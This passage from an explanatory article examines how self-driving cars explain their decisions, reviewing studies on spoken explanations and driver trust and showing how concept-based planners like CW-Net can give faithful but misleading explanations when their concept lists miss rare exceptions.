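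Speed and steering make a sensible comparison, because they give the viewer something to look at and describe the car's movement without explaining it. But a person was driving when the team recorded the scenes, and nobody in the study had to take over a moving car. The Rundown points out that nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

Better predictions can plausibly make driving safer. The AAA Foundation's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* describes a driving-simulator experiment with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. People who understood the system poorly were slower to notice when it failed to respond to an unusual event. They braked or steered later and came closer to a collision than people who understood it well.

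However, reading a display takes attention. According to the CW-Net team's project page, as reported by The Rundown, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production version must avoid distracting them. A safety driver who looks down to read "close to cyclist: 0.12" is not watching the road, just as Uber's operator in Tempe was not while looking at a video. The project page also calls the system a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations.

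### What the car is doing, and why

Researchers have studied short spoken explanations for more than a decade. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested drivers in a simulated car that could brake by itself. Just before the car braked, some drivers heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. A company that chose its messages by asking customers what they liked would have picked the reason alone and missed the safest option. (Koo and colleagues thank the carmaker Nissan for supporting the research.)

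These drivers still had to drive, which limits the comparison with a robotaxi. A robotaxi passenger can't brake, so "Obstacle ahead" can only prepare them for a jolt or reassure them that there was a reason for the stop.

Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations build trust only if they come before the car acts. CW-Net produces its concepts together with the planned trajectory, so a driver can in principle see them just before the manoeuvre. An answer to a passenger's question usually comes too late to build trust, but it may still help the passenger predict how the car will behave on the next ride.

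### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, based on situations that often lead to crashes. In one, the car crossed a highway from the far right lane to the far left to avoid an accident. In another, it slid on a wet road. The team dropped three scenarios because the car had made a mistake, such as speeding, and analysed the other 24.

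Errors in the car's explanations made people less satisfied with them and less comfortable relying on the car. The errors also lowered ratings of its driving ability, although the driving was identical. Many participants were students, the mean age was 23.6, and 73.7% were women, so the size of the effect may be different for passengers in general.

It can be reasonable to mark down the driving for a wrong explanation. If a car says it is braking for a dog and the passenger sees only a red light, the car may have mistaken something for a dog, and next time the mistake could matter. This inference works when the explanation comes from the same process as the decision, but an error made by a separate text generator reveals little about the driving.

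The study also mostly covers errors that passengers can notice. A wrong explanation that fits the scene can raise trust as much as a correct one. If the car in Motional's cyclist test had announced "stopping for cyclist", for example, a passenger would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Trust and prediction pull apart

Many studies of explanations ask people how much they trust the car. A more useful question is whether they rely on it when it can cope and step in when it can't. Let $G$ be the difference between the two:

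$$G = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{car copes}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{car fails}).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car copes with 95 of every 100 situations.

| Display | Relies when car copes | Relies when car fails | Overall reliance | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Always reassuring | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 77.5% | 50 points |

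The reassuring message produces the most reliance and would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire. But it doesn't help the driver spot a failure, and it makes the driver less likely to intervene during one. The informative display looks slightly worse overall because it makes people distrust the car in the five situations where they should.

By this standard, the cyclist test succeeded because the driver trusted the planner less. MIT AeroAstro writes that the technique could build "appropriate trust", which is the right aim if engineers accept that this will sometimes mean less trust.

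Asking people for a decision comes closer to measuring $G$ than asking for a rating does. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 people looked at scenes from an automated car whose interface gave either a lot of information or a little. In one scenario another vehicle merged unsafely, and in the other the automated car slowed down for no apparent reason. People chose whether to take over or let the car continue, then rated their confidence, comfort and trust. Calculating $G$ from such choices would also require scenes in which the car later fails, so that letting it continue is sometimes the wrong decision.

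### Exceptions that aren't on the list

People usually choose the concepts for a model like CW-Net before training it, as MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) notes of this family of methods. A fixed list suits routine driving better than exceptions, because many exceptions involve something nobody thought to list.

A police officer might wave a car through a red light when the planner's concept list includes "red light" and "pedestrian nearby" but nothing about officers. The original planner's summary $z$ may contain the officer's gesture. If the concept classifier discards it, the car waits and the display shows "red light". The explanation is faithful, but the decision is a mistake caused by wrapping the planner.

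The officer's gesture might also affect the decision through the value of another concept. Concept values are numbers, so the final stage could learn to go when "pedestrian nearby" is 0.64 and wait when it is 0.61. The car would then obey the officer, but the passenger would see an explanation about a pedestrian. This makes the small loss in driving performance harder to interpret. It may mean that the listed concepts cover nearly everything that matters on the benchmark, or that their values carry information their names don't suggest.

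CCW-Net's training doesn't solve this. Rountree and colleagues assume that the list captures the main factors behind the model's output. If "red light" is the only concept labelled as present when the officer waves the car through, the sufficiency rule pushes the model to link "red light" to the driver's action, which is to go. The model can learn this link because it represents each concept as a set of numbers that can vary with the context. The measurements could then show that "red light" caused the car to drive through the junction, which would be true of the model but useless to a passenger.

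Engineers can add concepts, and MIT AeroAstro mentions this as a next step. But each new concept needs labelled examples, which are scarce for rare events, and makes the display longer. Concepts should also be easier to understand if their names are words people already use. *Explainability in Automated Driving* derives such a vocabulary from observing people in instrumented vehicles and interviewing them after the drive. However, a planner may respond to differences between scenes that people have no word for.

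A missing concept also makes a blank display ambiguous. The low value for "close to cyclist" was a useful warning because the driver knew that the concept was on the list. If a driver sees a police officer but the display shows no matching concept, the driver can't tell whether the planner has missed the officer or the list has no concept for police officers. Motional could teach its safety drivers the whole list and what it leaves out, but a robotaxi passenger is unlikely to learn it for a ten-minute ride.
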